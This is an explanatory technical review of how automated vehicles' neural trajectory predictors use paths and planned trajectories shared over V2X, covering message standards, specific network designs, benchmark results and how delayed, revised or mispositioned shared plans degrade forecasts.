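# Trajectory prediction for automated vehicles when data shared by connected vehicles is wrong or missing

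## What a trajectory predictor does and what connected vehicles tell it

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. An automated vehicle needs these forecasts because it has to commit to its own movements before it can see what others do. For example, whether it can safely pull out in front of an approaching car depends on where that car will be in three or four seconds. Developers often use a neural network trained on large collections of recorded traffic to make these forecasts. The vehicle that runs the network and acts on its output is called the ego vehicle, and a road user whose future position it forecasts is called a target vehicle.

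Normally the network has to infer a target's future movement from its past movement. Connected vehicles also broadcast data about themselves by V2X (vehicle-to-everything) radio, which can include their planned route or even a timed plan of their movements. A correct plan removes much of the uncertainty from the forecast, but a wrong or outdated one may make the forecast less accurate, and often no plan will arrive at all.

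The predictor sits between perception and planning in the driving software. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar measurements into a list of road users and their positions, refreshed at fixed intervals. The predictor takes the recent positions of every road user and a map of the lanes, and produces forecasts. Planning then chooses the ego vehicle's own trajectory. *Graph-based Trajectory Prediction with Cooperative Information* (Strohbeck, Maschke and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual setup, in which the network produces several candidate trajectories for each target, each with a probability. The number of candidates is usually called K. One candidate would not be enough, because a car nearing a junction may turn or go straight on, and the average of those two paths would cross the kerb.

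### Scoring a forecast

Researchers mostly score a set of K candidates by the distance, in metres, between the true trajectory and the best candidate. The minADE (minimum average displacement error) is this distance averaged over all time steps, and the minFDE (minimum final displacement error) is the distance at the last time step. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the K candidates ends within 2 m of the true end point. Researchers can also compute the average and final distances for the top-1 forecast alone, which is the candidate with the highest probability.

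Suppose a car drives straight on at 10 m/s, so that it is 10, 20 and 30 m further along after one, two and three seconds. The predictor had offered three candidates:

| Candidate | Probability | Forecast positions after 1, 2 and 3 s (metres ahead, metres to the right) | Errors (m) | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 0.6 | (9, 0), (17, 0), (24, 0) | 1, 3, 6 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
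| Carries on | 0.3 | (10, 0), (19, 0), (28.5, 0) | 0, 1, 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Turns right | 0.1 | (10, 1), (17, 4), (22, 6) | 1, 5, 10 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

The minADE is 0.8 m and the minFDE is 1.5 m, which is below the 2 m threshold, so the case does not count as a miss. The forecast is good by these measures, even though the top-1 forecast, in which the car brakes, ended 6 m from the car's actual final position.

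minADE and minFDE measure the error of only the candidate closest to the true trajectory, and the planner cannot know in advance which candidate that will be. A false message from another vehicle could therefore shift most of the probability onto the wrong candidate and leave minADE almost unchanged, as long as one of the K candidates is still good. An assessor who sees only these two metrics would miss this kind of error.

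### Positions, paths and plans

A connected vehicle's most basic message reports its present state. In Europe this is the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) defines in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2025). A CAM gives the time and the sender's position, motion, dimensions and type. Vehicles send between one and ten CAMs a second. A vehicle sends a new one when its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, its position by more than 4 m or its speed by more than 0.5 m/s since the last message, and after one second at the latest. A crowded radio channel can lengthen the intervals within that limit. A car at a steady 50 km/h covers 4 m in about 0.3 seconds, so it sends roughly three messages a second. The North American counterpart is the Basic Safety Message.

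Vehicles can also share what their sensors detect about others, using what ETSI calls Collective Perception Messages. Shared positions and sensor data both improve the ego vehicle's picture of the present and recent past, but the predictor still has to estimate future motion.

With intent sharing, vehicles broadcast their plans as either an intended path or a planned trajectory. An intended path is a line along the road without times, while a planned trajectory is a sequence of future positions with a time for each. Two cars about to make the same left turn have the same intended path, but their planned trajectories differ if one will first wait ten seconds for a gap in the oncoming traffic.

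What a connected vehicle can send about its future motion depends on whether a human or an automated system is driving. Strohbeck and colleagues point out that a human-driven connected car may have only the route in its navigation computer to share. It has no data on when the driver will brake. An automated vehicle already computes a full planned trajectory to drive, and can transmit it.

When a vehicle sends a path, Strohbeck and colleagues still forecast its motion, but use the path to narrow the candidates. When a vehicle sends a planned trajectory, they use that plan instead of a forecast, and also as an input when the network forecasts the other vehicles. In their merging example, one car sends a path that goes straight on, so the network needs no candidate in which that car turns right. A second car sends a plan to accelerate and merge into the first car's lane, so the network can predict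 that the first car will adjust its speed. A third car sends nothing, so the network has to forecast its motion from its past movement and the map alone.

An error in a plan can thus cause harm in two ways. It can distort the forecasts of other vehicles, though the network may resist this if it was trained to handle bad inputs. It can also reach the planner directly as the sender's supposed future trajectory, with no network in between to correct it.

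### What the standards provide for in 2026

Three message standards have room for this kind of data, and they are at different stages.

The most complete written specification for sharing intent comes from SAE, an American engineering society that writes vehicle standards. Its *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (J3186) defines messages with which vehicles share and coordinate manoeuvres. The first edition dates from March 2023, and the catalogue of the British standards body BSI still lists it as current. J3186 makes intent sharing optional.

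ETSI is working on an equivalent, the Manoeuvre Coordination Service, which is at an earlier stage. It published *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* in April 2024. The specification itself, TS 103 561, was a draft in January 2025, and a year later *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) still described it as "ongoing".

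The third standard is the CAM itself. Its second release has an optional "path prediction container" for the sender's expected future path, and the version ETSI (2026) published in May still includes it. ETSI recommends including the container about once every 950 milliseconds, and sooner if the sender classifies the change since the last one as significant and potentially critical. The recommendation gives no figure for "significant", and ETSI does not specify the driving conditions under which a vehicle should make the prediction.

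Despite its name, the container can hold more than a path, since ETSI's common data dictionary describes the underlying data type as "a predicted path or trajectory". *cam_ts_PathPointPredicted Member List* (Busch, Küppers and Reiher, 2025) documents a software version of the message in which the fields for each point include a time offset and a confidence value for the position. A receiver should therefore check whether the times are present before it treats the points as a plan. The word "predicted" also seems broad enough to cover both an automated vehicle's actual plan and a car's prediction of what its human driver will do, which deserve very different amounts of trust.

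Evidence that vehicles use manoeuvre messages on real roads comes from trials. The cut-in paper describes a practical implementation of ETSI's messages, and *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) applies the service at junctions without traffic lights. These trials do not show how many cars in ordinary traffic send a plan. SAE and ETSI both let the manufacturer decide whether a car sends one, so a predictor meant for public roads in 2026 has to work when no nearby vehicle does.

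### When a vehicle sends a new plan

A plan goes out of date as soon as the sender changes it, so frequent messages are useful. But all the vehicles in range share the radio channel, which limits how often each can send. In *V2X Communications for Maneuver Coordination in Connected Automated Driving* (2023), Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues proposed a compromise called Tracking Trajectories. The sender compares its current plan with the last one it broadcast, and sends a new one only if the two have diverged.

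The comparison goes as follows. Every 0.1 seconds the vehicle takes its current plan, which in their simulations covers 10 seconds in 30 points. It drops the part of the old plan that now lies in the past, and extends the old plan at its final speed so that both cover the same period. It then measures the distance between the two at each point in time and takes the largest:

distance between plans = maximum over *i* of ‖*p*ᵢ(new) − *p*ᵢ(old)‖

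If the difference exceeds 1.5 m, the vehicle broadcasts the new plan. Lanes in the simulation are 3.5 m wide, so any lane change passes the threshold. A small but lasting change of speed also passes it, because a plan that is 0.2 m/s slower throughout is 2 m behind by the tenth second. If nothing changes, the vehicle still sends a message after a maximum interval, which the researchers set to 1 second in some runs and 9 seconds in others. It also sends one immediately when it asks another vehicle for cooperation or answers such a request.

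With the 1-second maximum and 30 vehicles per kilometre per lane, vehicles sent one message a second 95% of the time, compared with a constant ten under the fixed-rate comparison scheme. Because of the lighter load, a larger share of messages arrived and vehicles agreed on manoeuvres faster, but the information they held was older. Under this rule, the plan a receiver holds can differ from the sender's current plan by up to 1.5 m without any fault or lost message. That is most of the 2 m threshold for a miss in the metrics above.

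The same messages can also carry a desired trajectory, which the sender would follow if it did not conflict with the plan of a vehicle that has the right of way. A predictor that mistook this for the sender's planned trajectory would forecast a lane change that may never happen.

### What accurate plans are worth

Prediction matters because manoeuvres fail when vehicles misjudge how others will move. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, measured this for lane changes on a simulated 5 km motorway with three lanes in each direction, where a fifth of the vehicles were trucks. If another car blocked its lane change, a car could send a request for that car to make room by braking at 2 m/s² for one second and then holding its speed. Before sending the request, the car had to predict that the lane change would bring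 a benefit within five seconds and that the other car's braking would make it possible.

The researchers compared two ways of making that prediction. In the baseline, the car predicted its nearest neighbours would keep their current speed. In the intent-sharing case, it had the future trajectories of the vehicles immediately behind it and all vehicles up to 500 m ahead. They ran both at two traffic densities, with and without a stationary vehicle blocking the right-hand lane. A coordination counted as successful if the car completed the lane change as intended.

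| Scenario | Vehicles per km per lane | Successful, constant-speed baseline | Successful, intent sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 15 | 57% | 85% |
| Clear road | 25 | 41% | 79% |
| Blocked lane | 15 | 55% | 85% |
| Blocked lane | 25 | 47% | 79% |

Cars with better information gained mostly by not starting manoeuvres that were going to fail. On the clear road at the lower density, successful coordinations rose only from 4.1 to 4.4 per vehicle per hour, while failed ones fell from 3.1 to 0.7. In the denser traffic, the cars also completed more coordinations, 6.2 per vehicle per hour compared with 5.1. The failures were lane changes that ran out of time or that the car abandoned, not collisions.

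A real predictor would probably gain less than this, for two reasons. First, the baseline was among the simplest predictors possible. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues also tried constant acceleration, with similar results, but they did not test a neural network, which could presumably have anticipated some of the braking and lane changes that the baseline missed. Second, the shared intentions were nearly exact, because they were computed with the same mobility models that then moved the vehicles in the simulator. The researchers attributed the remaining failures mainly to traffic beyond the 500 m limit. The simulation did not include drivers who ignored the navigation or planners that revised their plans for a pedestrian. The improvements of 28 and 38 percentage points on the clear road are therefore closer to an upper limit for this kind of manoeuvre than to an estimate of what a neural predictor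 would gain from real vehicles' plans.

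## How shared paths and plans enter the network

In the lane-change simulation, shared plans replaced prediction. Strohbeck and colleagues, at Ulm University in Germany, instead kept the neural predictor and gave it shared paths and plans as additional inputs. Their 2023 network was the first built for this purpose, though some earlier networks could forecast one vehicle's motion by assuming that another would follow a given trajectory. The Ulm network accepts paths and planned trajectories from any number of vehicles and also works when no vehicle sends anything.

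### Four graphs

The network represents a traffic scene as graphs, which are sets of nodes with connections between some of them. Each node stands for something in the scene, such as a car or a short stretch of lane, and holds 256 numbers that describe it, called its features. The network repeatedly updates each node's features from those of the nodes connected to it, so that information spreads across the scene. There are four graphs:

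- The actor graph has one node for each road user.
- The lane graph has nodes along the centre of each lane. Connections run forwards and backwards along the lane and sideways to the lanes next to it.
- The path graph has a node every 2 m along each intended path that the ego vehicle has received, connected in order.
- The trajectory graph has nodes for the future positions in each planned trajectory received. These nodes connect only to nearby lanes and road users, not to each other. The researchers kept every third position, which made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

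Before filling these nodes, the network converts the data about each road user into a common format, a single sequence of past positions and, if the road user sent a planned trajectory, future positions. It fills missing positions with zeros. A vehicle that sent only a path also gets zeros for its future positions, because a path has no times. The path enters through the path graph instead.

The network then takes the difference between each position and the next, so that the sequence describes movement. A car that broadcasts a plan to stay at a red light for three seconds would have the same row of zeros as a car that broadcasts nothing. To tell the two apart, the network adds a flag to each time step, which is 1 if the data exist and 0 if they are missing.

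A small convolutional network turns the sequence into features by combining each time step with those around it. The features for the current time step go to the road user's node in the actor graph, and those for future time steps go to the nodes in the trajectory graph.

### The order in which information passes

The graphs then exchange information in a fixed order:

1. Lane nodes update each other, so that each describes the road around it.
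2. Lane nodes update nearby path nodes.
3. Path nodes update each other along each path.
4. Path nodes update the vehicle that sent the path.
5. Road users update nearby lane nodes, which now reflect who is there and, if a path was available, where that vehicle is heading.
6. Lane nodes update each other again.
7. Trajectory nodes update nearby lane nodes with information about who will be there later.
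8. Lane nodes update nearby road users.
9. Road users update each other.
10. Trajectory nodes update road users directly.

Finally, two ordinary network layers convert each road user's features into six candidate trajectories with probabilities. Steps 2, 3, 4, 7 and 10 are new, and the others follow LaneGCN, a 2020 predictor that uses only past movement and the map.

In steps 1, 3 and 6, where a graph updates itself, the new features of node *i* are

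*x*ᵢ′ = Σ over *c* Σ over *j* in *N*_c(*i*) of *x*ⱼ *W*_c

Here *c* is a type of connection, such as "next node along the path", *N*_c(*i*) is the set of nodes connected to *i* in that way, and *W*_c is a matrix of weights that the network learns for that type. Some connections skip ahead by two, four or eight nodes. Step 4 only uses path nodes within 7 m of the vehicle, so information about a turn 40 m ahead first has to travel back along the path to those nodes. With 2 m between nodes, the longest connections let information travel up to 64 m in the four rounds of updates in step 3, the distance a car drives in three seconds at about 75 km/h.

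In the steps that link two different graphs, the network weights each connection using the features of the two nodes and their relative position. For trajectory nodes, it also uses the time of the planned position, as a fraction of the forecast period. The network can therefore distinguish a lane that a truck will block in half a second from one it will block in three seconds. Step 10 connects nodes up to 100 m apart, so a plan can affect the forecast of a vehicle that is still far from the sender.

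None of these inputs indicates how trustworthy a plan is. The flag only shows whether data is available, and the network has no input for a message's age, its sender's identity or the confidence value that a Cooperative Awareness Message can attach to each point of a path. Any safeguard against an unreliable plan has to come from training or from checks on the message before it reaches the network.

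### Vehicles that send a full trajectory get no forecast

When a vehicle broadcasts its plan, Strohbeck and colleagues use that plan instead of a forecast for the vehicle. This is probably the most important design choice for an assessor. The planner receives six candidate trajectories with probabilities for an ordinary target, but only one trajectory for a vehicle that broadcasts its plan, even if that trajectory is implausible given the vehicle's past movement.

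The researchers used each vehicle's recorded future as a stand-in for its plan. A network that received this recording and had to predict the same vehicle would simply learn to copy its input, so they never scored the network on a vehicle that had sent a trajectory. All their accuracy figures are for targets that sent a path or nothing. The experiments therefore do not show whether the network could correct a sender's faulty plan. An engineer who wants an independent prediction could run the network again without that plan, since it accepts any mixture of inputs, but this would add computing time and the researchers did not try it.

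### Results with accurate inputs

The researchers trained and tested the network on Argoverse, a public collection of recorded urban traffic, using 205,943 scenes for training and 39,472 for validation. Each scene gives two seconds of past movement, from which the network forecasts the next three seconds for one designated target. The table shows the results on the validation scenes when the shared paths and trajectories matched what the vehicles did. The last column gives the final error of the top-1 forecast, and the other measures use the best of all six candidates.

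| All other vehicles send | Target sends | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate | Top-1 final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.715 | 1.093 | 10.4% | 3.092 |
| Paths | Nothing | 0.711 | 1.078 | 10.3% | 3.096 |
| Trajectories | Nothing | 0.684 | 1.036 | 9.9% | 2.939 |
| Nothing | Path | 0.584 | 0.753 | 4.1% | 2.453 |
| Paths | Path | 0.580 | 0.742 | 4.0% | 2.454 |
| Trajectories | Path | 0.559 | 0.715 | 3.8% | 2.355 |

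The target's own path improves the prediction far more than anything its neighbours send. It reduces minFDE by 31%, while the full trajectories of all the neighbours together reduce it by 5%. The miss rate falls from 10.4% to 4.1%, which is about 2,500 fewer misses in the validation scenes.

The main reason is that a path shows which way the target will go. Without it, the six candidates have to cover both direction and speed, and there may be no candidate for a turn. In one published example, the network missed a turn entirely until it received the path. With the path, the network can use all six candidates for different speeds along it. A neighbour's trajectory only helps if the neighbour affects the target, typically because it is driving just ahead. Even then, the network has to infer how the target will respond. Neighbours' paths help very little, since they do not show when the neighbour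 will be in the way.

A shared path does not specify when the vehicle will reach each point, and the top-1 results reflect this. The final error of the most probable candidate falls by only 21%, to about 2.5 m, and that candidate still misses by more than 2 m in 45% of scenes. A planner that relies mainly on the top-1 forecast would therefore gain less than the minFDE figures suggest.

The test may also somewhat overstate how much the paths help. The researchers made each path from the target's recorded future movement, so it ended within about 2 m of the target's actual final position. A route from a navigation computer would continue for kilometres and would not reveal that position. The end point is unlikely to explain most of the gain, though, because the researchers randomly stretched and shortened the paths in training to discourage the network from using it, and longer paths still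 helped in a separate test.

The error fell almost linearly as more neighbours shared data. In early deployment, if a tenth of them sent trajectories, the expected improvement in minFDE would be about 6 mm, which is negligible. The benefit of receiving a target's own path does not depend on how many other vehicles send theirs. An ego vehicle would get this benefit for each connected car it meets, including cars with human drivers who follow their navigation.

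Without cooperative inputs, the network was about as accurate as LaneGCN, which reached a minFDE of 1.08 m. More recent predictors might predict some of the missed turns without a shared path and so gain less from one, but this remains untested.

### What came after the Ulm network

A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no neural predictor that uses plans broadcast by other vehicles. The search did not cover driving systems built on language models or those that convert sensor data directly into driving commands, so some of these may use such plans. A likely obstacle is the lack of data. Strohbeck and colleagues noted in 2023 that no dataset contained connected vehicles that had transmitted their planned trajectories.

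Several recent systems come close to using plans shared by other vehicles. *CAMNet* (2025) is a graph network that forecasts from the state each vehicle reports at each time step in Cooperative Awareness Messages. *CoPAD* (Wu, Qiao and Zhang, 2025) merges the past tracks of road users as seen by vehicles and by roadside sensors. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (Steiner, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives a predictor a route and a goal, but only those of the ego vehicle.

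In *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), automated vehicles exchange intentions at simulated junctions without traffic lights. Each intention is either to stop or to go. A separate arbitration step uses it to decide whether the receiving vehicle may enter the junction, and no trajectory predictor uses the intention as input.

Two other designs use shared forecasts. A forecast from a roadside camera or another car can be better than the ego vehicle's own because the camera or car has a better view of the target, but it includes no information from the target's driver or planner. Results for these systems are therefore of little help in judging the value of shared plans. They are still useful for comparing where shared data can enter the network and how well each arrangement tolerates noise and delay.

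### Co-MTP: forecasts from the roadside

*Co-MTP* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) predicts trajectories on roads with sensors mounted above the traffic. The roadside unit tracks road users, forecasts their movements and sends the tracks and forecasts to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's network combines them with the vehicle's own tracks, the map and the vehicle's planned trajectory.

Like the Ulm network, Co-MTP represents the scene as a graph and marks missing time steps. It first fills gaps in the ego vehicle's tracks with roadside data, but also keeps the original roadside tracks as separate nodes so that the network can learn how the two views differ. The ego vehicle's plan and the roadside forecasts are also nodes, connected to the nodes for past movement. A transformer, a type of network that learns how much weight to give each connection, then updates all the nodes.

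The researchers tested Co-MTP on V2X-Seq, a set of more than 50,000 ten-second recordings of real traffic seen by both vehicles and roadside sensors. They added the inputs in stages:

| Inputs | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's tracks only | 0.989 | 1.600 | 22.2% |
| Roadside tracks only | 0.938 | 1.512 | 20.8% |
| Both sets of tracks | 0.852 | 1.337 | 18.3% |
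| Both, with ego plan | 0.838 | 1.265 | 17.2% |
| Both, with roadside forecasts | 0.799 | 1.199 | 16.6% |
| Both, with ego plan and roadside forecasts | 0.765 | 1.147 | 15.9% |

Information about the future reduced minFDE by 14% compared with the two sets of tracks alone. The ego plan contributed less to this reduction than the roadside forecasts, and even that contribution may be overestimated. V2X-Seq does not provide the plan the vehicle had at the time, so Zhang and colleagues imitated it with a smooth curve (a fifth-degree polynomial) fitted to the vehicle's recorded future motion. The curve therefore reflects any braking for events that a real plan could not have foreseen.

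It is less clear why the roadside forecasts help, because the researchers produced them with the same model from roadside tracks that the ego vehicle's network also receives. Perhaps the network benefits from having initial forecasts of everyone's movements, which it can use to adjust each forecast, but the experiments do not test this.

They also tested the effect of a position error of 0.2 m and, separately, a delay of 0.5 seconds:

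| minFDE (m) | Undisturbed | 0.2 m error | 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of tracks | 1.337 | 1.357 | 1.358 |
| Both, with ego plan and roadside forecasts | 1.147 | 1.229 | 1.185 |

The version with information about the future was more sensitive, with the position error increasing its minFDE by 7%, compared with 1.5% for the version without. It was still more accurate than the other version was with undisturbed data, so the additional inputs are worth having at these levels of disturbance. Neither test included a forecast of the wrong manoeuvre, such as a car that turns after the roadside unit predicted it would go straight on.

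### Late fusion: combining finished forecasts

The other design, called late fusion, leaves the predictor unchanged and combines the vehicles' separate forecasts afterward. An earlier system, *CMP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), did this only in part, since its vehicles shared compressed lidar data as well as forecasts. A trained network merged the forecasts, allowing for a delay of 100 milliseconds. On OPV2V, a simulated dataset with up to seven connected vehicles per scene, sharing sensor data cut the five-second minADE from 2.22 m to 1.96 m, and sharing forecasts too cut it to 1.86 m, so most of the gain came from better perception.

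In *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues, 2026), vehicles share only forecasts. Up to ten times a second, each vehicle broadcasts where it expects the road users around it to go, with a variance to show how uncertain each position is. The researchers aimed for messages of at most 1,500 bytes, about a twentieth of the size of the compressed lidar data in CMP.

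The receiving vehicle discards the part of each forecast that already lies in the past, then matches the rest to the road users it knows about. If it can see a road user and is tracking it well, it ignores the forecasts received for that road user. It uses them to correct its own forecast only if its sensors have lost the road user for several steps or its uncertainty has risen well above the usual level. For a road user it cannot see at all, it builds the forecast entirely from what others sent.

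The researchers combine forecasts using Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth curve over time and gives less weight to positions with a larger variance. As a simplified example, suppose two vehicles forecast the same hidden cyclist at 10 m and 12 m along the road, with variances of 1 and 4 m². Weighting each position by the inverse of its variance gives 10.4 m. If the second vehicle were overconfident and reported a variance of 0.25 m², the result would be 11.6 m. The method assumes the reported variances are accurate, and Abdel Madjid and colleagues list better calibration as future work.

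The method fuses forecasts outside the predictor, so vehicles with different predictors can cooperate without joint training. But it fuses the forecasts for each road user separately, so information about a hidden cyclist who is about to cross does not change the forecast for the car that will have to brake, whereas it could in the Ulm network.

Fusion produced small gains. The researchers reported a miss rate, the share of road users for whom the vehicle had no matching forecast, and a success rate, the share of all road users whose forecast ended within 0.5 m of their true position. This miss rate is unrelated to the 2 m threshold used above. On the test set of V2V4Real, which two vehicles recorded on real roads, fusion reduced the miss rate from 54.4% to 52.8% for one vehicle and from 45.1% to 43.4% for the other. Their success rates rose from 24.9% to 26.6% and from 37.8% to 39.0%. On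 DeepAccident, a set of simulated collision scenarios, success rates rose by less than half a percentage point.

In one configuration on OPV2V, removing road users hidden from the ego vehicle cut its success rate from 55.2% to 36.5%, and shared forecasts raised it to only 38.2%. Most road users that had no forecast before fusion still had none afterward. Adding more senders did not reliably help. On the validation scenes, going from one sender to six added about two percentage points for one of the vehicles, but on the test scenes the improvement stopped at two or three senders.

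Forecasts could get worse when vehicles predict different lengths of time ahead. A vehicle forecasting three seconds ahead had an average final error of 3.85 m when it received two-second forecasts from other vehicles, compared with 3.65 m when it received three-second forecasts. This mismatch would presumably be common among vehicles of different makes, so a receiver should check how far ahead a forecast extends before using it.

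Delayed and lost messages had little effect. The researchers dropped up to 10% of messages and simulated delays based on field measurements of a common V2X radio technology. The delays work out to about 40 milliseconds for a 1,000-byte message. The improvement in success rate on the V2V4Real test data shrank from 1.69 to 1.59 percentage points for one vehicle and from 1.22 to 1.13 for the other. These delays were less than a tenth of the half-second delay in the Co-MTP test, and no sender falsified its forecast.

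## The ways shared data can be wrong, and by how much

The Co-MTP tests covered a position error of 0.2 m and a delay of half a second. Messages about a vehicle's future movement can go wrong in other ways, and some of the errors are much larger. A message may arrive late or never. The sender may revise its plan after sending it, drive the planned route at a different speed, or take another route. It may also misjudge its own position or heading. The plan may end before the period the receiver wants to forecast, be only a forecast itself, or be deliberately false.

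Suppose a car driving straight at 15 m/s (54 km/h) broadcasts a plan to hold that speed for three seconds, which would take it 45 m. The last column of the table shows how large each fault must be to cause an error of 2 m, the threshold for a miss, at the end of the plan.

| Fault | Size of the error | Example | Error after 3 s | Fault that causes a 2 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late message, read as if new | speed × delay | 0.5 s delay | 7.5 m | 0.13 s |
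| Plan revised after sending | ½ × change in acceleration × time² | Car brakes at 1 m/s² | 4.5 m | 0.44 m/s² |
| Right route, wrong speed | (1 − β) × planned speed × time | β = 0.8 | 9 m | β = 0.96 |
| Wrong route | 2 × distance since the routes split × sin(angle / 2) | 10 m past a right-angled turn | 14 m | 1.4 m past the turn |
| Wrong position | the position error itself | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 2 m |
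| Wrong heading | distance ahead × sin(angle) | 1° | 0.8 m | 2.5° |

The speed factor β is the ratio of the actual speed to the planned speed. A delay or a position error shifts every point of the plan by the same amount, while the other errors grow along the plan. If β is 0.8, the car is 3 m short of its planned position after one second and 9 m short after three. A 1° heading error shifts a point 50 m ahead by about 0.9 m sideways.

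Even errors below 2 m can matter. If a car is in the centre of a 3.5 m lane, a sideways error of more than 1.75 m puts its reported position in the next lane.

### Missing and late messages

The share of targets for which a receiver has a usable plan is roughly the share of vehicles that send plans multiplied by the chance that a recent message got through. A short search found no measurement of the share of vehicles that send plans. *CAMASA* (2026) describes more than 40 million Cooperative Awareness Messages sent in city traffic by production cars with V2X radios, mostly Volkswagens. It lists position, speed, heading and pedal use among the messages' contents, but no plans. Roadside receivers collected the messages, so the dataset does not count cars that sent nothing.

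*Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2023) measured packet delivery on two Michigan highways, one urban and one rural. A car drove along each highway and broadcast ten messages a second about its intended motion to a parked receiver. Packets ranged from 51 to 1,231 bytes, and larger ones were lost more often. Losses were heavier on the urban highway, where traffic and buildings blocked the signal. *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) reported that delivery on the rural highway stayed relatively high up to about 200 m, and that some packets arrived from 1,000 m away.

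*COOPERSCENE* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured radio links between three cars and a roadside unit at junctions, motorway ramps and car parks. When the cars shared a reduced set of lidar points, about 38% of packets were lost and the delay was about 31 milliseconds, though both figures fluctuated. These figures are for shared sensor data. Loss and delay might be lower or higher for shared plans, depending on packet size and traffic on the channel.

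A lost packet matters more if the sender transmits rarely. If each packet had an independent 38% chance of loss, a car sending ten a second would lose three in a row about 5% of the time, leaving a gap of 0.4 seconds. A car sending one plan a second would leave a two-second gap after a single loss. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a building that blocks one packet will probably block the next. But a long plan remains useful for a while. In simulations by Wang and colleagues (2023) with a ten-second horizon and ten messages a second, the benefit to a merging car barely changed until delivery fell below about 40%.

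A car moving at 15 m/s travels about 0.5 m during a delay of 31 milliseconds. The wait for the next message is often longer. The cars in *CAMASA* sent one about every 400 milliseconds, in which time the same car travels 6 m. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (Gupta, Ard and colleagues, 2026) measured delays of 0.1 to 2 seconds under a deliberate overload of the roadside unit, during which the car would travel 1.5 to 30 m.

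A receiver can remove most of the error from a delay if the message includes the time when the sender made the plan, because it can then read the plan from the correct point. Any difference between the two vehicles' clocks still causes an error. Wu and colleagues put the synchronisation error in three earlier datasets, including V2V4Real and V2X-Seq, at 30 to 50 milliseconds. The example car travels 0.45 to 0.75 m in that time.

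### Plans that the sender does not follow

Correcting the time does not help if the sender has changed its plan. Strohbeck and colleagues note that a vehicle may have to slow down for something unforeseen, such as a road user who has just come into view, or may be able to go faster because its original plan was cautious. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² makes the old plan wrong by 2 m after two seconds.

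This error lasts until a new message arrives. Under the Tracking Trajectories rule, the braking would trigger a message almost immediately, so large errors are most likely when that message is lost or when the sender transmits on a slow, fixed schedule.

Updates do not necessarily correct a wrong speed. If a car predicts its driver's motion from the speed limit but the driver habitually goes 10% slower, every new message repeats the mistake. The example plan stays within 2 m for three seconds only if its speed is right to within 4.4%. When Strohbeck and colleagues imitated inaccurate plans, they drew β at random between 0, where the car stands still, and 2, where it goes twice as fast as planned. They chose this range for training and did not base it on measurements. At either extreme, the example plan would be off by 45 m after three seconds.

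Speed errors and delays can cancel or reinforce each other. Suppose the example plan arrives 0.5 seconds late and the receiver reads it as new. Three seconds later, the plan puts the car 3 m too far ahead if the car is driving at 0.8 times the planned speed, and 18 m too far back if it is driving at 1.2 times the planned speed. Adding the sizes of the two separate errors would give 16.5 m in both cases.

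A wrong route causes a large error soonest. At a right-angled junction, the planned and actual positions are 2 m apart 1.4 m after the routes split. At a motorway exit that leaves at 5°, they are 2 m apart after about 23 m. Strohbeck and colleagues assume that route changes are rare compared with speed changes, which is plausible for an automated vehicle, but they give no data. For a human driver, how often the route changes depends on whether the navigation is on and whether the driver follows it. The search found no measured rate of wrong routes.

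It also found no field measurement of how far vehicles depart from the plans they broadcast. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because without such a measurement nobody can tell which of the errors above are typical.

The closest substitute comes from a test track, where Wang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drove a car with its cruise control set to 13.4 m/s. They used the recordings to set limits on the car's speed over the next ten seconds, at 0.55 m/s below and 0.44 m/s above its current speed. A car that stayed at the lower limit would fall 1.7 m behind a constant-speed plan after three seconds and 5.5 m behind after ten. Cars in ordinary traffic would probably depart further from their plans, because the cruise control in these tests had nothing to react to.

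In simulations by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, when cars shared their intentions, most successful lane changes happened close to the intended time. But this comparison leaves out the failed lane changes, where the traffic departed most from what the cars had expected. Trials in which vehicles already broadcast their plans could measure how far vehicles depart from them by logging each plan and comparing it with the sender's later positions.

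### Errors in the sender's position and heading

A vehicle can follow its plan exactly and still broadcast that plan with the wrong coordinates. Most vehicles locate themselves by satellite, and buildings can block or reflect the signals. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes the resulting errors as metre-level and changing over time.

In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) simulate errors in the positions of road users that another vehicle reports. Any error in the reporting vehicle's estimate of its own location carries over to these positions. The simulated errors are random, with a standard deviation of up to 2 m, or up to 5 m in a stress test. The 2 m figure matches an earlier model of satellite positioning error and is not a new field measurement.

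If the errors along and across the road are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the chance that the total error exceeds 2 m is exp(−2²/2σ²), which is 0.03% for σ = 0.5 m, 14% for 1 m and 61% for 2 m. By comparison, Salehi and colleagues assume a standard deviation of at most 0.14 m for objects that the ego vehicle's own sensors detect. Research cars can often locate themselves much more accurately than this V2X model assumes. The cars in COOPERSCENE, for example, reached centimetre-level accuracy using corrected satellite positioning and further alignment, so data from such cars may understate the errors of production cars.

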